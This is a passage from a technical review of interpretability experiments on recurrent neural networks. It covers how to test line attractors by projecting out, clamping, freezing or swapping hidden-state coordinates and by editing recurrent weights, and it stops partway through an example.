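The last words of a review also carry extra weight, through a different mechanism. A positive or negative word has a large initial effect on the output, which settles to a lower level over about 50 tokens. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo traced this initial excess to two modes with time constants of about 20 and 7 tokens. Projecting the subspace of those modes out of the hidden state reduced or eliminated the excess for "awesome", "good", "bad" and "awful". To measure how the excess affected accuracy, they left the modes in place and added 50 padding tokens to each review so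 the excess could fade. Accuracy fell by 0.05% on the test set, or 20 reviews, and by 0.2% on the training set, or 1,000 reviews.

All of these experiments kept the line attractor and removed other directions. They provide good evidence that the GRU needs the modifier subspace to handle context but can integrate without that subspace. They do not test whether it can integrate without the line attractor.

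### A word-count model with modifiers

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo supported their account in a different way, by building the mechanism into a much simpler model. A bag-of-words classifier gives each word x a weight β(x) and adds up the weights. The extended model lets a modifier change the contribution of a word that comes s positions later:

β(x) + α e^(−s/τ) β_mod(x)

Each modifier has a strength α and a time constant τ, and β_mod is a second set of word weights. Suppose "not" has α = −2 and τ = 4, and both weights for "good" are 1. "Good" contributes 1 − 1.56 = −0.56 directly after "not", but 0.73 eight words after it, because the effect of "not" has mostly faded.

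The researchers allowed 400 modifiers and up to three sets of modifier weights. They also added terms for the start and end of the review. The last column below gives the share of the GRU's 2.27-point advantage over bag of words that each version recovers.

| Model | Accuracy on Yelp | Share of the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.57% | 0% |
| With start and end terms, shared word weights | 93.99% | 19% |
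| With start and end terms, separate word weights | 94.37% | 35% |
| With modifiers, shared word weights | 94.76% | 52% |
| With modifiers, separate word weights | 95.40% | 81% |
| With modifiers, start and end terms, separate word weights | 95.63% | 91% |
| GRU | 95.84% | 100% |

Modifiers account for most of the full model's gain over bag of words. This fits the removal results, where the modifier subspace mattered far more than the start or end of the review. But the full model has six weights per vocabulary word, compared with one for bag of words, and some of its gain could come from patterns that the GRU handles differently. The full model does not simply reproduce the GRU, since it scored 90.75% on IMDB, compared with 89.63% for the GRU and 91.59% for the LSTM.

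The model nearly matches the GRU on Yelp using only a running sum with short-lived modifiers. We can't infer from this where the GRU stores its sum, because a total spread over several slow modes would produce the same accuracy as a total on a single line.

### Removing the line or plane itself

A search of published work on sentiment analysis, text classification, working memory and path integration found no experiment that projects a line or plane attractor out of a trained network's hidden state. The test would be easy to run on the Yelp GRU. The experimenter could project out the line once, halfway through a review, taking a neutral fixed point as the origin. If the line holds the running total of sentiment, the final output should be close to what the network produces when it starts at that fixed point and reads only the second half. If the output still reflects the first half, the network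 has stored information about it elsewhere.

With a plane attractor, the experimenter could remove one dimension at a time. Aitken and colleagues studied three-class news networks in which this plane is triangular. Removing the axis through the "sports" corner, with the triangle's centre as the origin, would hold the sports score at a middle value and preserve the comparison between the other two classes, so the network would always choose one of those two. With equal class sizes, accuracy should fall to about two-thirds of its original level, whereas removing the whole plane should reduce it to about one-third.

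In the published test closest in method, Saha and colleagues removed the motion, colour and context axes by projecting each one out about the origin. They also fitted an axis for the network's choice but did not remove it. The choice axis is the most likely of the four to follow a line attractor, because the network has to accumulate evidence towards its choice.

Saha and colleagues also searched for orthogonal motion and colour subspaces of between 2 and 50 dimensions, but removing them never impaired one judgement while sparing the other. The selective 15-dimensional removal described earlier was oblique. It multiplied the hidden state by an invertible matrix Q, set 15 of the resulting coordinates to zero and mapped the state back with Q⁻¹, which extends the removal I − rlᵀ to many dimensions. An oblique projection may therefore separate two functions when an orthogonal one fails.

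*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (2026) describes a single edit to the hidden state, made before the network starts to run. Its recurrent networks control navigating agents, which typically took about 250 steps to converge on a solution from a standard start. Starting them with a hidden state saved from a converged run cut this to about 50. The researchers then divided the saved state into two parts using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in one dataset that correlate most strongly with another. Randomising the most correlated directions returned the time to about 250 steps, while randomising the remaining ones left it at about 50. This clearly shows that the most correlated directions carry the useful information, but the researchers found them through correlation, not fixed-point analysis.

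Among path integration studies, *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* comes closest to clamping an attractor. Its agents have a line attractor that preserves their location when they stop without a reward. The researchers clamped principal components of the activity one at a time and found that the agents needed the first, second and fourth both to do the task and to represent their location. However, those components come from the whole trial, including periods of movement, when the network has a point attractor ahead of the agent's position instead of a line attractor. Clamping them therefore disrupts the agents' tracking while they move as well as their memory while they are still.

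## Clamping and freezing coordinates

Projecting out a subspace holds its coordinates at the value they have at the centre c. An experimenter can hold them at any other value just as easily. If a = Uᵀ(h − c) are the current coordinates and a* the desired ones, the experimenter replaces the hidden state after each update with

h′ = h + U(a* − a)

This sets the coordinates in the subspace to a* and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. From the next step on, though, the rest of the state responds to a* instead of the value the network computed.

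### Choosing the value

The value chosen for the coordinate determines what the experiment tests. The table below shows five choices for the one-coordinate integrator, whose inputs are +1, +2, −1 and +2 and whose correct output is 4. Every edit happens before the readout. Suppose x averages 1 over the test trials, and the experimenter copies a value from another trial when that trial's total is −2.

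| Value imposed | x after each input | Output | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 3, 2, 4 | 4 | |
| Zero, at every step | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | Does the task depend on this coordinate at all? |
| The mean, at every step | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | Does it depend on how this trial differs from the average? |
| A chosen value, 5, at every step | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5 | Does a value produce the behaviour that belongs to it? |
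| The current value, frozen after the second input | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | Do later changes in the coordinate matter? |
| The other trial's value, inserted once after the second input | 1, −2, −3, −1 | −1 | Does the coordinate carry a total from one trial into another? |

Zero and the mean are the same value only if the experimenter measures coordinates from the mean state. Zero has no special meaning in a trained network, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) makes the same point about transformers. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which studies attention heads (the parts of a transformer that move information between words), splits a head's output into a mean and a deviation that depends on the input. Setting the output to zero removes both, while setting it to the mean removes only the deviation. Using the mean can be less informative, and in preliminary experiments it often hardly distinguished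 one group of heads from another.

The mean also depends on which trials go into it. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that this kind of edit deletes information that varies across the reference inputs and preserves what is constant. If an experimenter averages the sentiment coordinate over only positive reviews, the clamp gives every review a positive total, and the network will label them all positive.

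### Freezing

Freezing preserves what the network has stored so far and blocks everything that comes later, which makes it the complement of a single erasure. Erasing once after the second input left the integrator with an output of 1, the sum of the last two inputs. Freezing at that point gives 3, the sum of the first two. The two outputs add up to 4, the output of the intact network.

That sum can be used to check for a second copy of the total. Suppose the readout averages x with another coordinate that holds the same total. Freezing x then gives 3.5 and erasing it gives 2.5, for a sum of 6, because the untouched copy contributes to both. The check is exact only in a linear network without a constant in its readout, but in a trained network, a sum well above the total would still suggest that the network also stores the total elsewhere.

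Because 3 and 4 are both positive, a test that scores only the sign needs trials in which the evidence reverses after the freeze. With inputs of +1, +2, −4 and −1, the correct total is −2 but the frozen output is 3.

Freezing the coordinate along a line attractor should have little effect while the input is irrelevant, because the state stays still then anyway. If freezing it through a run of neutral words changes the answer, either those words were not neutral for the network or part of the total had not yet been added to the coordinate. The second case can occur in the two-unit network from earlier, which starts at (3, 1) and would normally settle at (5, 0) because the second coordinate adds 2 to the first over time. Freezing the first coordinate at 3 blocks this addition, so the state ends at (3, 0). Freezing the stored value l·h instead changes nothing, because it is already constant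 at 5. An experimenter who can only freeze along the line should wait until the fast modes have decayed.

### Damage from the value itself

Any clamp removes information about the current input and inserts a value in its place. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Spoofing makes the network respond as if the input were different, or produces a combination of activations that never occurred in training.

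An earlier example shows how to separate them. For a coordinate with a mean of 7, clamping to 0 gave every review an output of −7 and clamping to 7 gave an output of 0, yet both scored 50%. If the output is the log-odds that a review is positive, the cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes, is 0.69 with the coordinate at 7 and 3.50 with it at 0. The loss is 2.81 higher at 0 because that clamp makes the output strongly negative for every review.

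Li and Janson propose clamping to the constant that gives the lowest average loss. They prove that no replacement independent of the input can do better, because the expected loss of a random replacement is an average of the losses from constants and cannot be lower than the lowest of them. Any loss beyond that of the best constant is therefore due to spoofing, meaning that the inserted value itself misleads the rest of the network.

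The test used GPT-2 small, a transformer language model, on sentences that it has to complete with the right name. For the median component, replacing its value with the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero, 33.0% as much as using the mean, and 17.7% as much as using its value from a random other input. Most of these components' apparent importance therefore came from the replacement values. It is unknown whether the proportions are similar in recurrent networks, but finding the best constant would be easy for a line attractor because it is a single number.

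The bound does not apply to freezing, because a frozen coordinate still contains information from the first part of the trial. It also does not apply to clamping a coordinate to a value from a trial chosen to resemble the current one.

### Values from another trial

In an interchange intervention, the experimenter replaces a value with one from another trial. This can do more than delete information, because the experimenter can predict the output the new value should produce. The choice of trials matters here too. Csordás and colleagues started with the sequence the network should produce after the edit. They made one input by replacing some of its tokens at random, and the other by replacing the remaining tokens. For a target of b, d, a, c, one input might be X, d, Y, c and the other b, 4, a, 1. The network can then produce the target only by combining the two memories. The output is wrong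 if the edit has no effect or if it replaces the whole memory.

Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, applied the same approach to a running count. They trained GRUs and LSTMs on sequences of 1 to 20 demonstration tokens followed by a trigger. The network then has to produce the same number of response tokens and then an end token. It never receives the number itself as an input or label.

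In the version with separate demonstration and response tokens, the networks behaved most like a program that counts up before the trigger and down to zero after it. The top two principal components of one GRU fit this account: the state moved along a line during the demonstration, jumped sideways at the trigger and moved back along a parallel line. A network with a line attractor might count this way, but the components alone do not show that the points on the line are fixed points.

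To test the count, the researchers trained a rotation matrix Q so that a block of the rotated coordinates Qh would hold it. At a single step, they replaced that block in one trial with the same block from another, then let the network continue. If the first trial has three responses left and the second has seven, the network should now produce seven more and stop. A swap succeeded only if every remaining token was correct.

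Correlation was again a poor guide to what to edit. In an LSTM with 20 units, two units closely followed the count, but copying both succeeded in only 39.9% of trials. The failures showed no consistent pattern, such as being off by one. In an LSTM of the same size, a single learned direction transferred the count in 82.6% of trials. That direction came from an oblique version of the method, which uses a general invertible matrix instead of the rotation.

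When demonstrations and responses used the same token, rotations succeeded relatively rarely in the GRUs, but oblique swaps of the count succeeded over 95% of the time. Oblique swaps were just as successful for a different program, which keeps separate counts of demonstrations and responses. Each program's variables may be combinations of the other's. Grant and colleagues point out that the single count is the difference between the two separate counts. A successful oblique swap therefore shows that the network uses the information, but is weaker evidence about how the network represents it.

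Success also fell gradually as the counts and the difference between the swapped counts grew. An experimenter who clamps a coordinate far from its current value should therefore expect some failures, even if the subspace is right.

### The low-dimensional activity clamp

Hawes and Nolan's *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* has the most detailed use of clamping on a network with a line attractor. Their agent moves along a track 200 units long and has to stop in a reward zone between 95 and 105. At each step it chooses to stop or go, and going moves it forward at a random speed. It receives its speed as an input but not its position. On half of the trials, a cue comes on inside the zone. On the others the zone is hidden, so the agent has to work out its position by adding up its speeds.

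The main agent is a vanilla recurrent network with 512 ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. A four-layer decoder turns the hidden state into a choice between stopping and going. The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 20 for stopping in the zone and a penalty of 0.2 for each unnecessary stop.

To look for attractors, the researchers ran a fixed-point search from 1,000 states that the agent had visited. With the speed input at zero, the stable fixed points formed an approximate line that covered the part of the track before the reward zone. They also trained a network on a version of the task where the speed was never zero. When they set this network's speed input to zero, its state drifted away from the usual path and the location information disappeared. This suggests that the line attractor develops because the task includes stops.

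Hawes and Nolan call their intervention a low-dimensional activity clamp. It has five steps:

1. Record the intact network for 5,000 time steps and compute the principal components of its activity. This gives a mean state μ and a matrix V with one component per column.
2. In a new run, let the network compute its hidden state h as usual, then convert it to component values, p = Vᵀ(h − μ).
3. Replace the chosen entries of p with the clamp values, which gives p′.
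4. Convert back to unit activities, h′ = μ + Vp′.
5. Send h′ both to the decoder and to the next recurrent update, then repeat from step 2.

With all 512 components, V is a complete set of perpendicular axes, so the two conversions lose no information, and the network runs exactly as before if no entries are edited. Because p measures deviations from μ, setting a component to 0 sets it to its mean rather than silencing any unit.

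As in the V-shaped memory, the mean may not be a state that the network uses. The agent's states form a loop in the first two components, and each part of the loop corresponds to a part of the track. The mean may lie inside the loop, where it corresponds to no place on the track. Clamping both components to 0 would then leave the agent with no location rather than an average one.

### Keeping only the leading components

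A clamp can instead hold most of the state at its mean and leave only a few components free, which tests whether those components are sufficient for the task. Success is easier to interpret than failure, because a network that still works did not need the activity the clamp removed.

The agent could track its location with only the first four components, though decoding was slightly worse and its behaviour was impaired. It needed 15 components to collect more than 99% of the reward on both cued and uncued trials, and more than 35 when the researchers changed the distribution of speeds. So about 3% of the dimensions support the task under training conditions, but that is many more than the one or two a line or plane attractor would occupy. Hawes and Nolan attribute much of the extra dimensionality to signals that correct errors in the location estimate. They studied these signals by editing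 the recurrent weights.

Clamping components one at a time gave more mixed results. The third component mainly carries speed, and setting it to 0 seemed to matter only when speeds differed from those in training. This may be because 0 is the component's value at the average training speed, which is a reasonable estimate until the average changes. Testing only familiar speeds would have made the component appear to do nothing.

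The sixth component explains just 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it to 0 reduced performance on uncued trials by 93%. It hardly affected how well the researchers could decode the agent's location. The network therefore still encoded the location, but the agent no longer stopped in the right place, so the component might help turn a location into a decision. The 93% drop could also occur because the decoder cannot handle the altered state, although the researchers checked that activity stayed within its normal range.

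Clamping gave similar results across 92 successfully trained networks, which varied in size, activation function and number of layers, so the results are unlikely to be specific to the main agent.

### Clamping the agent to a place

In a further experiment, Hawes and Nolan clamped components 1 and 2 to their average values at a particular place on the track and let the agent run. They repeated this for 100 places.

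The agent did not stop anywhere when the clamp corresponded to a place far from the reward zone, but it stopped all along the track when the clamp corresponded to a place in or just before the zone. On cued trials, the agent responded to the cue only if the clamped location was close to the zone, so even a direct signal that it had arrived did not fully override its internal location.

This is stronger evidence than the loss caused by clamping component 6. An agent can fail for many reasons, including damage unrelated to location, and such damage might also explain an agent that never stops. But it would not explain why the same edit to the same two components makes the agent stop everywhere when the imposed values come from the reward zone. The researchers could predict both outcomes from the track. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) applies the same standard to looped transformers, which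 pass their state through the same layers repeatedly. An intervention there has to produce the computation that the new state implies, not just make the model worse.

The same work warns that replacing a whole state can transfer several properties at once, and a milder version of that concern applies here. The agent can only stop or not stop, so the experiment can distinguish places near the zone from places far away, but not 40 from 60. Components 1 and 2 might affect behaviour through a signal that means "close enough to stop", even though researchers can decode the exact location from them.

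The experiment also does not show where the network stores the agent's location. The clamp acts at every step and feeds both the decoder and the recurrence, so the agent would behave the same way if the two components only passed a location stored elsewhere to the decoder.

A single edit would address both problems. Suppose the agent has stopped at 60, where the line attractor holds its location, and the experimenter sets components 1 and 2 once to their values for 80. If the network stores the agent's location in these components, the agent will continue as though it were at 80 and stop between about 75 and 85, which is 20 units too early. If another part of the state holds the location, the edit should fade and the agent should stop in the zone as usual.

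Editing individual units gave the researchers some evidence of this kind. They could predictably shift the stopping place by changing fewer than 2% of the units if they chose the ones with the largest measured effects on behaviour. They had to change more units when they chose them by their weight in the principal components. As with the two LSTM units that tracked the count, a unit's place in the low-dimensional representation did not show how much it influenced behaviour.

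### Randomising part of a saved state

Li, Wu and colleagues combined injection with a sufficiency test in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*. A GRU controls an agent that explores a 10-by-10 maze and sees only a 3-by-3 window of cells at a time. When the agent reaches the goal, it returns to the start but keeps its hidden state, so it can use what it has learned on the next attempt. A saved hidden state cut this adaptation from about 250 steps to about 50 (the peaks of the histograms).

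To find out which part of the saved state was responsible, the researchers needed directions related to the route. They turned each route into an image that is brightest along the path and fades with distance, then used canonical correlation analysis to match these images with hidden states. The test has four steps:

1. Project the saved state onto the matched directions, ranked by correlation.
2. Replace either the top K coordinates or all the others with random numbers.
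3. Map the result back to a hidden state with the pseudo-inverse of the projection.
4. Start the agent in that state and count the steps until it settles.

The top coordinates alone were sufficient to preserve the gain, and randomising them removed it. Together, these results rule out that randomising just any part of the state would remove the gain. But Li, Wu and colleagues do not report K, so the size of the sufficient subspace is unclear. The correlations remained above 0.7 for at least ten directions, which suggests that the subspace could have many more than two dimensions.

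This is also a weaker kind of sufficiency than in the track experiment, because the coordinates are randomised only once. The trained networks tend to return to their usual path after a disturbance, so the random numbers may fade within a few steps, and the network may rebuild the missing coordinates from the ones it kept and could then use them for the rest of the episode. Hawes and Nolan prevented this by holding the unwanted components at their means at every step.

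The structure in the maze agent is also a cycle. The hidden state travels around a closed loop as the agent repeats its route, and different routes have different loops. Unlike a state on a line attractor, this state has to keep moving for the behaviour to continue, so freezing the loop's coordinates would stop the cycle even if the network stored the route perfectly. A single edit at the start is the fairer test of this kind of memory, since the network can then continue around whichever loop the edit selects.

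## Cutting the readout or the recurrence instead of the state

A line attractor often points in nearly the same direction as the readout weights, as it does in the Yelp GRU. Projecting it out of the hidden state then removes most of what the readout uses, so the output collapses regardless of where the network stores its memory. The hidden state feeds both the readout and the next update, so an experimenter can avoid this problem by cutting only one of these paths.

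The one-coordinate integrator example included both cuts. Removing x only from the readout's copy gave an output of 0 and left the total of 4 intact. Removing x after the readout gave an output of 2, which is the last input alone. Only the second cut tests memory, because the readout still works and anything missing from the output must have depended on what x carried from one step to the next.

### A coordinate that only relays the total

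Suppose another network keeps its total in a coordinate c, and x is a relay. At every step, the network adds the new input to the old value of c and writes the result to both c and x. The readout uses only x. Both coordinates take the values 1, 3, 2 and 4 in turn, and the output is 4, as before.

| Intervention | Output if x stores the total | Output if x relays it from c |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
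| Remove x from the readout only | 0 | 0 |
| Remove x from the state at every step, before the readout | 0 | 0 |
| Remove x from the recurrent path only | 2 | 4 |

If an experimenter chose x because it matched the readout and then projected it out of the state, they would wrongly conclude that x held the memory. Only the last row distinguishes the two networks.

The same ambiguity affects a line attractor in any linear network. Let Q = I − UUᵀ, where the columns of U span one or more right eigenvectors of the recurrent Jacobian J. Since J maps this subspace into itself, QJ = QJQ. If the edited state after some step is Qh, where h is the intact network's state, then the next edited state is

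Q(JQh + J_in x) = Q(Jh + J_in x)

which is again the intact state with the subspace removed. The final output is therefore w·Qh_T, or equivalently (Qw)·h_T. A network with an untouched memory and a trimmed readout would give exactly the same output.

Taking the output before the removal solves this, because the readout then receives JQh_{T−1} + J_in x_T, which includes all of the latest input. Regressing the output on the inputs at each position is more informative than scoring only the sign, which would miss the loss here. The weights on the four inputs are all 1 in the intact integrator and 0, 0, 0 and 1 after the recurrent cut.

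In code, the experimenter passes Qh to the next update and sends the unedited h to the readout. In a vanilla network, this is equivalent to replacing the recurrent weight matrix W with WQ. A GRU also copies part of its old state into the new one without passing it through a weight matrix, so editing the matrices alone would leave the copied part unedited.

### Cutting two modes from the readout

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo may have cut the readout when they removed the two modes behind the Yelp GRU's transient response to positive and negative words. To find these modes, they linearised the network around a typical fixed point on the line, removed one mode at a time from the linear model, and recorded how much the prediction changed immediately after such a word. The two modes, 78 and 194, have timescales of 19.57 and 6.63 tokens respectively.

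Removing both modes from the full network reduced or abolished the transient, but the paper describes the removal in two ways. The text describes projecting the hidden state out of the subspace that the modes define, which would stop the modes from influencing later updates. The figure caption describes removing the readout's projection onto the modes, which would change only the output and let the hidden state evolve normally.

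By the argument above, the two versions give the same output for exact eigenvectors of a linear network. The state stays fairly close to the line after a single word, so the discrepancy probably makes little difference to the main finding that the transient reaches the output through these two modes. It matters more when asking whether the rest of the network uses the modes, because a readout cut provides no evidence about that.

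Neither version tests long-term memory, and these modes decay too quickly to provide it. Over the 50 padding tokens used in a related test, mode 78 keeps about 8% of its amplitude and mode 194 keeps about 0.05%.

### When the readout and the dominant activity coincide

Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues, in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, explain when a network's largest activity points along its readout. They write the output as

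y = ρ ‖w‖ ‖h‖

where ρ is the cosine of the angle between the readout weights w and the hidden state h. The task fixes the output, and stable dynamics prevent the activity from becoming very small. The size of the readout weights therefore determines ρ. If the output has to be 1 and ‖h‖ is 10, readout weights of length 0.2 require ρ = 0.5, an angle of 60°. Readout weights of length 10 require ρ = 0.01, which is almost a right angle. The researchers call networks with a large ρ aligned and those with a small ρ oblique.

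They confirmed this by training noisy networks on five neuroscience tasks, starting from either small or large readout weights. In one task, the output was a signal that rotated in a plane. The two largest principal components reconstructed this output almost perfectly in an aligned network (R² = 0.99) and hardly at all in an oblique one (R² = 0.005). In the oblique network, it took eight components to reach an R² above 0.9, even though five explained 90% of the variance in the network's activity.

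The default settings in common software give large readout weights, so an experimenter cannot assume alignment but can measure it before choosing a cut. The effect of alignment can be calculated for an idealised line attractor with direction r, where the left eigenvector is also r and every other mode vanishes in one step. Removing the readout direction w from the recurrent path changes the slow eigenvalue from 1 to 1 − ρ², where ρ is now the cosine of the angle between r and w. At ρ = 0.5 the eigenvalue is 0.75, and only 6% of the memory survives ten steps. At ρ = 0.01 it is 0.9999, and 98% survives 175 steps. Removing the readout direction from the recurrent path of an oblique network can therefore leave the memory almost intact, even though the output depends on that direction.

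Schuessler and colleagues found a similar separation when they pushed the state once and let the network continue. In the rotation task, a push along the readout had a lasting effect on the aligned network. In the oblique network, the same push made the output jump much further at first, but the output then returned to its normal course. A push along the first principal component had a lasting effect on both networks. In the long run, across the five tasks, aligned networks were about equally sensitive to the two kinds of push, while oblique networks were much less sensitive to pushes along the readout.

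A simple preliminary test for a line attractor is to push the state along the readout direction w, wait for the fast modes to decay, and check whether the output has stayed at its new value. If it has, w overlaps with the left eigenvector of a slow mode, and removing w from the state will damage the memory as well as the output.

### Why edits to the recurrence test persistence

A line attractor is a set of states along which the network holds its position. Projecting the line out of the state shows whether the task needs that coordinate, but not what holds it in place, since a coordinate that the network refreshes from elsewhere at every step may be just as necessary. Editing the recurrent weights instead removes the feedback that holds the value, while inputs can still move the state along the line and the readout can still measure it.

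The networks that Krause and colleagues studied make the role of feedback explicit. Leaving out noise, their update is

h_t = 0.9 h_{t−1} + 0.1 (W tanh(h_{t−1}) + Bu)

where u is the input and B contains the input weights. Without recurrent feedback, every unit loses 10% of its activity per step. Along a line attractor, the feedback replaces exactly that 10%. If the experimenter scales the feedback along the line by a factor g, the eigenvalue becomes 0.9 + 0.1g, and a linear approximation predicts how fast the memory should fade:

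| Feedback strength g | Eigenvalue along the line | Memory left after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 7.7% |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.5% |

A match between the predicted and measured decay would be much stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy, because many kinds of damage can lower accuracy but few would make old inputs fade at the predicted rate.

Because the network uses the same weights throughout a trial, editing them can affect not only storage but also how the network processes inputs or reaches a decision. An experimenter could isolate the effect on storage by swapping in the edited weights only after the network has stored a value and restoring the originals before it has to respond.

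### Deleting self-connections in the track agent

The track agents in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* provide the most direct test of feedback. An earlier experiment clamped these agents' activity. For this one, the researchers edited the recurrent weights of the main 512-unit agent, starting with a singular value decomposition:

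W = Σᵢ sᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

Each term is a weight mode, which is a mode of the weight matrix and not an eigenvector of the Jacobian. It reads the state along vᵢ, multiplies the result by the singular value sᵢ, and writes it along uᵢ. The first two singular values are on average 5.2 times the mean of the rest. Activity along u₁ and u₂ closely follows the agent's location, and these directions nearly match the first two principal components of the activity.

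The strength with which a mode feeds back onto itself is

uᵢᵀWuᵢ = sᵢ (vᵢ·uᵢ)

so a mode can be strong without sustaining itself. If vᵢ and uᵢ are perpendicular, the mode passes its signal to other modes and keeps none of it, as each link in a feedforward chain does. Hawes and Nolan set individual self-connections to zero and converted the matrix back to ordinary weights. This subtracts (uᵢᵀWuᵢ)uᵢuᵢᵀ from W and leaves the mode's connections with all the others intact.

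Deleting the self-connection of mode 1 or mode 2 reduced reward on uncued trials to 0%. Deleting the self-connections of the later modes tested, from mode 4 to mode 10, had no effect. This is strong evidence that the agent depends on feedback within the two directions that track its location.

These deletions are weaker evidence about the line attractor that preserves the agent's location while it stands still, because they also affect how the agent tracks its location while moving. The researchers also ran the deletions at half the standard speed, which the agent had not experienced in training, so a complete failure there does not establish that the agent would fail completely at its usual speed. Applying the edit only during stops would separate its effect on holding a location from its effect on tracking one. If feedback holds the stationary agent's location, the agent should lose its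 place during a long stop and then resume from the wrong location. Repeating the fixed-point search with the edited weights would show whether the line attractor itself had disappeared.

The researchers measured the influence of single units by applying the recurrent cut from the integrator example to one unit at a time. They set the unit's recurrent output to zero, left its connection to the output layer intact, and measured how far the most likely stopping place moved.

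### How many modes the agent needs

Hawes and Nolan also rebuilt the recurrent weights from only the k strongest modes. At the training speeds, a rank of 5 was enough for the agent to earn more than 75% of the reward, and its first stops still fell in the reward zone. But it stopped too often after the zone, and its location signal was noisier. Earning more than 99% of the reward required a rank of at least 224.

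The gap was larger at unfamiliar speeds. At half speed, a network of rank 128 no longer earned any reward on uncued trials. At double speed, low-rank networks stopped too early, and only networks of rank above 128 matched the full network's first stops.

These figures are compatible with the harmless self-connection deletions from mode 4 onwards, because truncation also removes a mode's connections to other modes. When the researchers deleted only the inputs from later modes to mode 1 or 2, uncued reward at half speed quickly fell to 0%. Deleting inputs to the later modes left it above 99%. The later modes therefore contribute by influencing the first two, and they do not need to sustain their own activity to do so.

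Reducing the network's rank at a single moment showed that the modes beyond the first two help correct errors in the location signal. The researchers simulated an agent moving at constant speed and changed its speed for one step. The location signal in modes 1 and 2 overshot or undershot its correct value, depending on the agent's position, and the full network corrected the error on the next step. When the researchers reduced the network to rank 2 just before that correction, the error remained. The network needed more than 224 modes to correct it as well as the full network did.

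Agents that navigate a two-dimensional maze showed the same pattern. At rank 64, these agents earned the maximum reward but still navigated less efficiently and had a less accurate location signal than the full network. After a one-step change of speed, the error in mode 1 stayed below 0.2 activity units in the full network but exceeded 1.0 at rank 2.

A few strong modes are enough to produce a rough location signal, while many weak ones keep it accurate. An experimenter who removes only the weak modes and sees accuracy collapse could easily mistake lost precision for lost memory. The size and direction of the errors help distinguish the two, because an agent with a slightly wrong estimate should consistently stop in the wrong place.

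### Operative dimensions

Singular values measure how strongly a weight matrix amplifies any possible state, including states that the network never visits. Krause and colleagues designed operative dimensions to avoid this. For a unit vector a, they remove one direction from what the recurrence can write:

Ŵ = W − a(aᵀW)

They then compare the next state under W and Ŵ. From the update equation, the two differ by a distance of

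Δf = 0.1 |a·W tanh(h)|

Δf is largest when a points along the recurrent input W tanh(h), and zero when a is perpendicular to it, so each visited state contributes a single direction. Krause and colleagues collect these directions from more than 100 states along the network's average trajectories, weight each one by its Δf, and combine them with another singular value decomposition. The resulting column dimensions are in effect the principal components of the recurrent input, computed without subtracting its mean. A second version removes row dimensions, which are directions that the recurrence reads.

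The researchers trained 20 networks on each of two tasks, context-dependent integration and sine wave generation at different frequencies. The table lists the number of dimensions they needed to bring the error within four times the original. The counts for high-variance dimensions come from one example network per task.

| Task | High-variance dimensions of W | Operative columns | Operative rows |
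|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 88 | 15 | 27 |
| Sine waves | 86 | 29 | 41 |

The low counts partly result from the method. The column dimensions are constructed to preserve the recurrent input at the sampled states, so the edited network must take nearly the right step there. The experiments also show that small errors do not build up over a trial, which was less obvious in advance. Krause and colleagues note that their method guarantees nothing away from the sampled states. A network rebuilt this way could lack the feedback that corrects unusual disturbances, and this correction is part of what makes a set of states an attractor.

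Their analysis of the jump in error at rank 61 shows the risk of scoring a weight edit only by its effect on the output. Ranks 60 and 61 produced nearly the same local dynamics except in the region where trials begin. That small difference sent trials with opposite correct answers to the same endpoint, so the output was wrong even though the dynamics elsewhere had barely changed.

Operative dimensions can also distinguish one integrator from another. The context-dependent network has an approximate line attractor for each context. With only the dimensions derived from one context, the network performed poorly in the other. Dimensions derived from trials with one choice, however, transferred fairly well to trials with the opposite choice. The two contexts thus rely on largely different parts of the weight matrix, while both ends of a line attractor rely on the same part.

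### Checking the dynamics after an ablation

An experimenter can also check whether an edit removed the dynamics it targeted. *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models* (Torre, Viscione and colleagues, 2025) does this in vanilla ReLU networks trained to reproduce the output statistics of hidden Markov models from random input alone. A hidden Markov model switches at random between discrete states, each with its own probabilities of producing each output. The main analyses use networks with 150 units and 100 noisy inputs.

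These networks settle at a single fixed point without input, but noise drives the state around a closed orbit, where it lingers in slow regions that correspond to different outputs. In the network trained on a two-state model, two groups of three "kick neurons" start the transitions between slow regions, one group for each direction. Larger populations accumulate the noise and drive the kick neurons.

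Torre and colleagues multiplied either the kick neurons' activity or the noise-drive those neurons receive from the noise-accumulating populations by 0 or 2. They compared edited and intact runs that started from the same state and received the same noise for 60 steps. Multiplying by 0 kept the state in its current slow region, while multiplying by 2 made it overshoot the opposite region. The same manipulation of neurons outside the noise-accumulating populations left the switching intact.

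The researchers also recomputed the eigenvalues of the Jacobian. Ablation eliminated the critical pairs of complex eigenvalues associated with the rotation, which fits a return to dynamics around a single fixed point. Doubling the activity left the number of pairs unchanged. The researchers edited activity and drive, not weights, but silencing a unit has the same effect on the recurrence as deleting all its outgoing weights. This follows from the ReLU Jacobian, in which a silent unit contributes nothing to the next state.

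The same check would strengthen an experiment on a line attractor. After an edit, the eigenvalue near 1 should fall to the predicted value while the others stay roughly the same. If the output fails but the eigenvalue near 1 does not change, the edit has probably damaged the readout or input processing.

### Approximate attractors and slow manifolds

Almost any small change to the weights of a network with an exact line attractor destroys the continuous row of fixed points. Ságodi and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, explain why such a network can still be useful as a memory. The line becomes a slow manifold, a curve that attracts nearby states and along which they drift slowly. The drift speed depends on the size of the change, so the memory error can be bounded over a limited time.

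A one-coordinate example shows why a short task may not reveal the difference. Let the update be

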